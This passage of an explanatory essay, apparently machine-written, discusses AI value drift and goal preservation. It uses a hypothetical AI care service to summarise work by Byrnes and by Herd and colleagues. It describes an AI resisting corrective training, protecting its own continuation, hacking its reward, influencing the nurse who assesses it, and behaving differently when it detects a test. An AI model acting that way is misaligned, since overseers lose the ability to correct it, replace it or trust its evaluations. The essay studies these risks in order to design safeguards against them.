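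The AGI may itself decide to avoid experiences that would change its desires, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them. It would usually have a reason to, since new desires could get in the way of its current goals. A man campaigning for nuclear disarmament, for example, will turn down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because his campaign would suffer. This tendency protects the care service's values if they are already good, but makes the service resist training meant to correct them if they are bad. Byrnes considers the tendency a strong default but not inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change with age.

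The most promising option may be to update an AGI's desires only in some circumstances. Byrnes thinks human compassion works roughly like this. People learn what others feel mainly when they are physically together, and they don't unlearn it when they are alone. He would refuse to vaporise a planet of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea for his wife, even if nobody would ever know. An AGI whose reward depended only on outward behaviour would learn from every undetected offence that it can gain by breaking rules.

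A designer could borrow the idea by letting the service's concern for Ben change only after a nurse examines him in person, never after a telephone survey. That would remove much of the reward for clever calls, though the service could still try to influence the nurse. It also wouldn't stop one desire from crowding out another. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that desires about outcomes may eventually squash virtues such as honesty.

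Fixing values permanently would conflict with the humanist view that people should keep testing them against experience. But people could revise the service's values every few years and train a new version, if the old version let them replace it.

### Change from within

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent's effective goals can change after its makers finish building it.

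| Kind of change | What happens | A case in the care service |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | The agent starts to value new things | Full rotas usually mean healthy clients, so it comes to want full rotas |
| Representation drift | Its concepts change, so an old goal has a new meaning | It starts to count its chat program as company |
| Motivation hacking | It edits its own goals or reward | It sets its reward to the maximum and leaves it there |
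| Representation hacking | It alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | It looks after a simulated Ben who is always well |

People's motivations change all the time. They learn to like mushrooms, and they come to want money because of what it buys. Designers could prevent such changes in a machine by fixing its goal in code and never letting anything else acquire value. But then a great deal depends on what the goal means, and that meaning can shift as the machine learns. A machine that must pursue "company" as its designers defined it can't use its intelligence to ask what they meant.

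Drift can also help a value outlast its original justification. Herd and colleagues mention a Christian who loses his faith but still thinks he should help the poor. He began helping because God commanded it, but came to value helping for its own sake. A care service that valued many things about its clients' lives might similarly withstand a change in one concept. For example, it might still care whether Ben laughed even if it came to doubt that loneliness was a need.

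Herd and colleagues therefore see a dilemma. A human-like motivation system keeps its values when its concepts change, but it risks drifting and hacking itself. Fixed goals reduce those risks, but a change in a single concept could be catastrophic.

Whether an agent would hack itself depends on how it compares plans. Suppose looking after Ben gives the service a reward of about 10 a day, and it considers setting its reward permanently to 100. If it picks the plan with the higher predicted reward, it will make the change. If it first predicts what the world would be like and then judges that world by its present goals, it will see that Ben would be left alone with a shortfall of 4, and it will leave its reward as it is. A service that did hack itself could still be harmful, because it would have a reason to keep itself running and stop anyone from interfering.

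Herd and colleagues accept the logic of judging plans by present goals but aren't fully convinced it would work in practice. Predicting the world for every possible thought takes a lot of computing, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. An agent that relied partly on faster, learned reactions might be more efficient and would probably outcompete one that didn't. As a compromise, Herd and colleagues suggest that the agent use quick reactions to direct its thoughts but fully predict the consequences before it acts. This still wouldn't rule out the simulated Ben unless the designers defined the goal so that no simulation could satisfy it.

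Telling the machine to check with people is sensible but doesn't solve the problem. An instruction like "Ask before you do anything Ben might not like" relies on the machine's idea of what Ben might not like, and that idea can drift too.

Constitutions have the same weakness. Their meaning depends on the model's knowledge, which changes with each round of training, so "Meet people's needs" could gradually come to mean something else even if the text stayed the same. One safeguard would be to keep a file of cases that people have already settled, such as whether an evening of artificial chat counts as company for Ben, and rerun them after every update. A changed answer would alert the managers before Ben lost his visits, as long as the service didn't detect that it was being tested.
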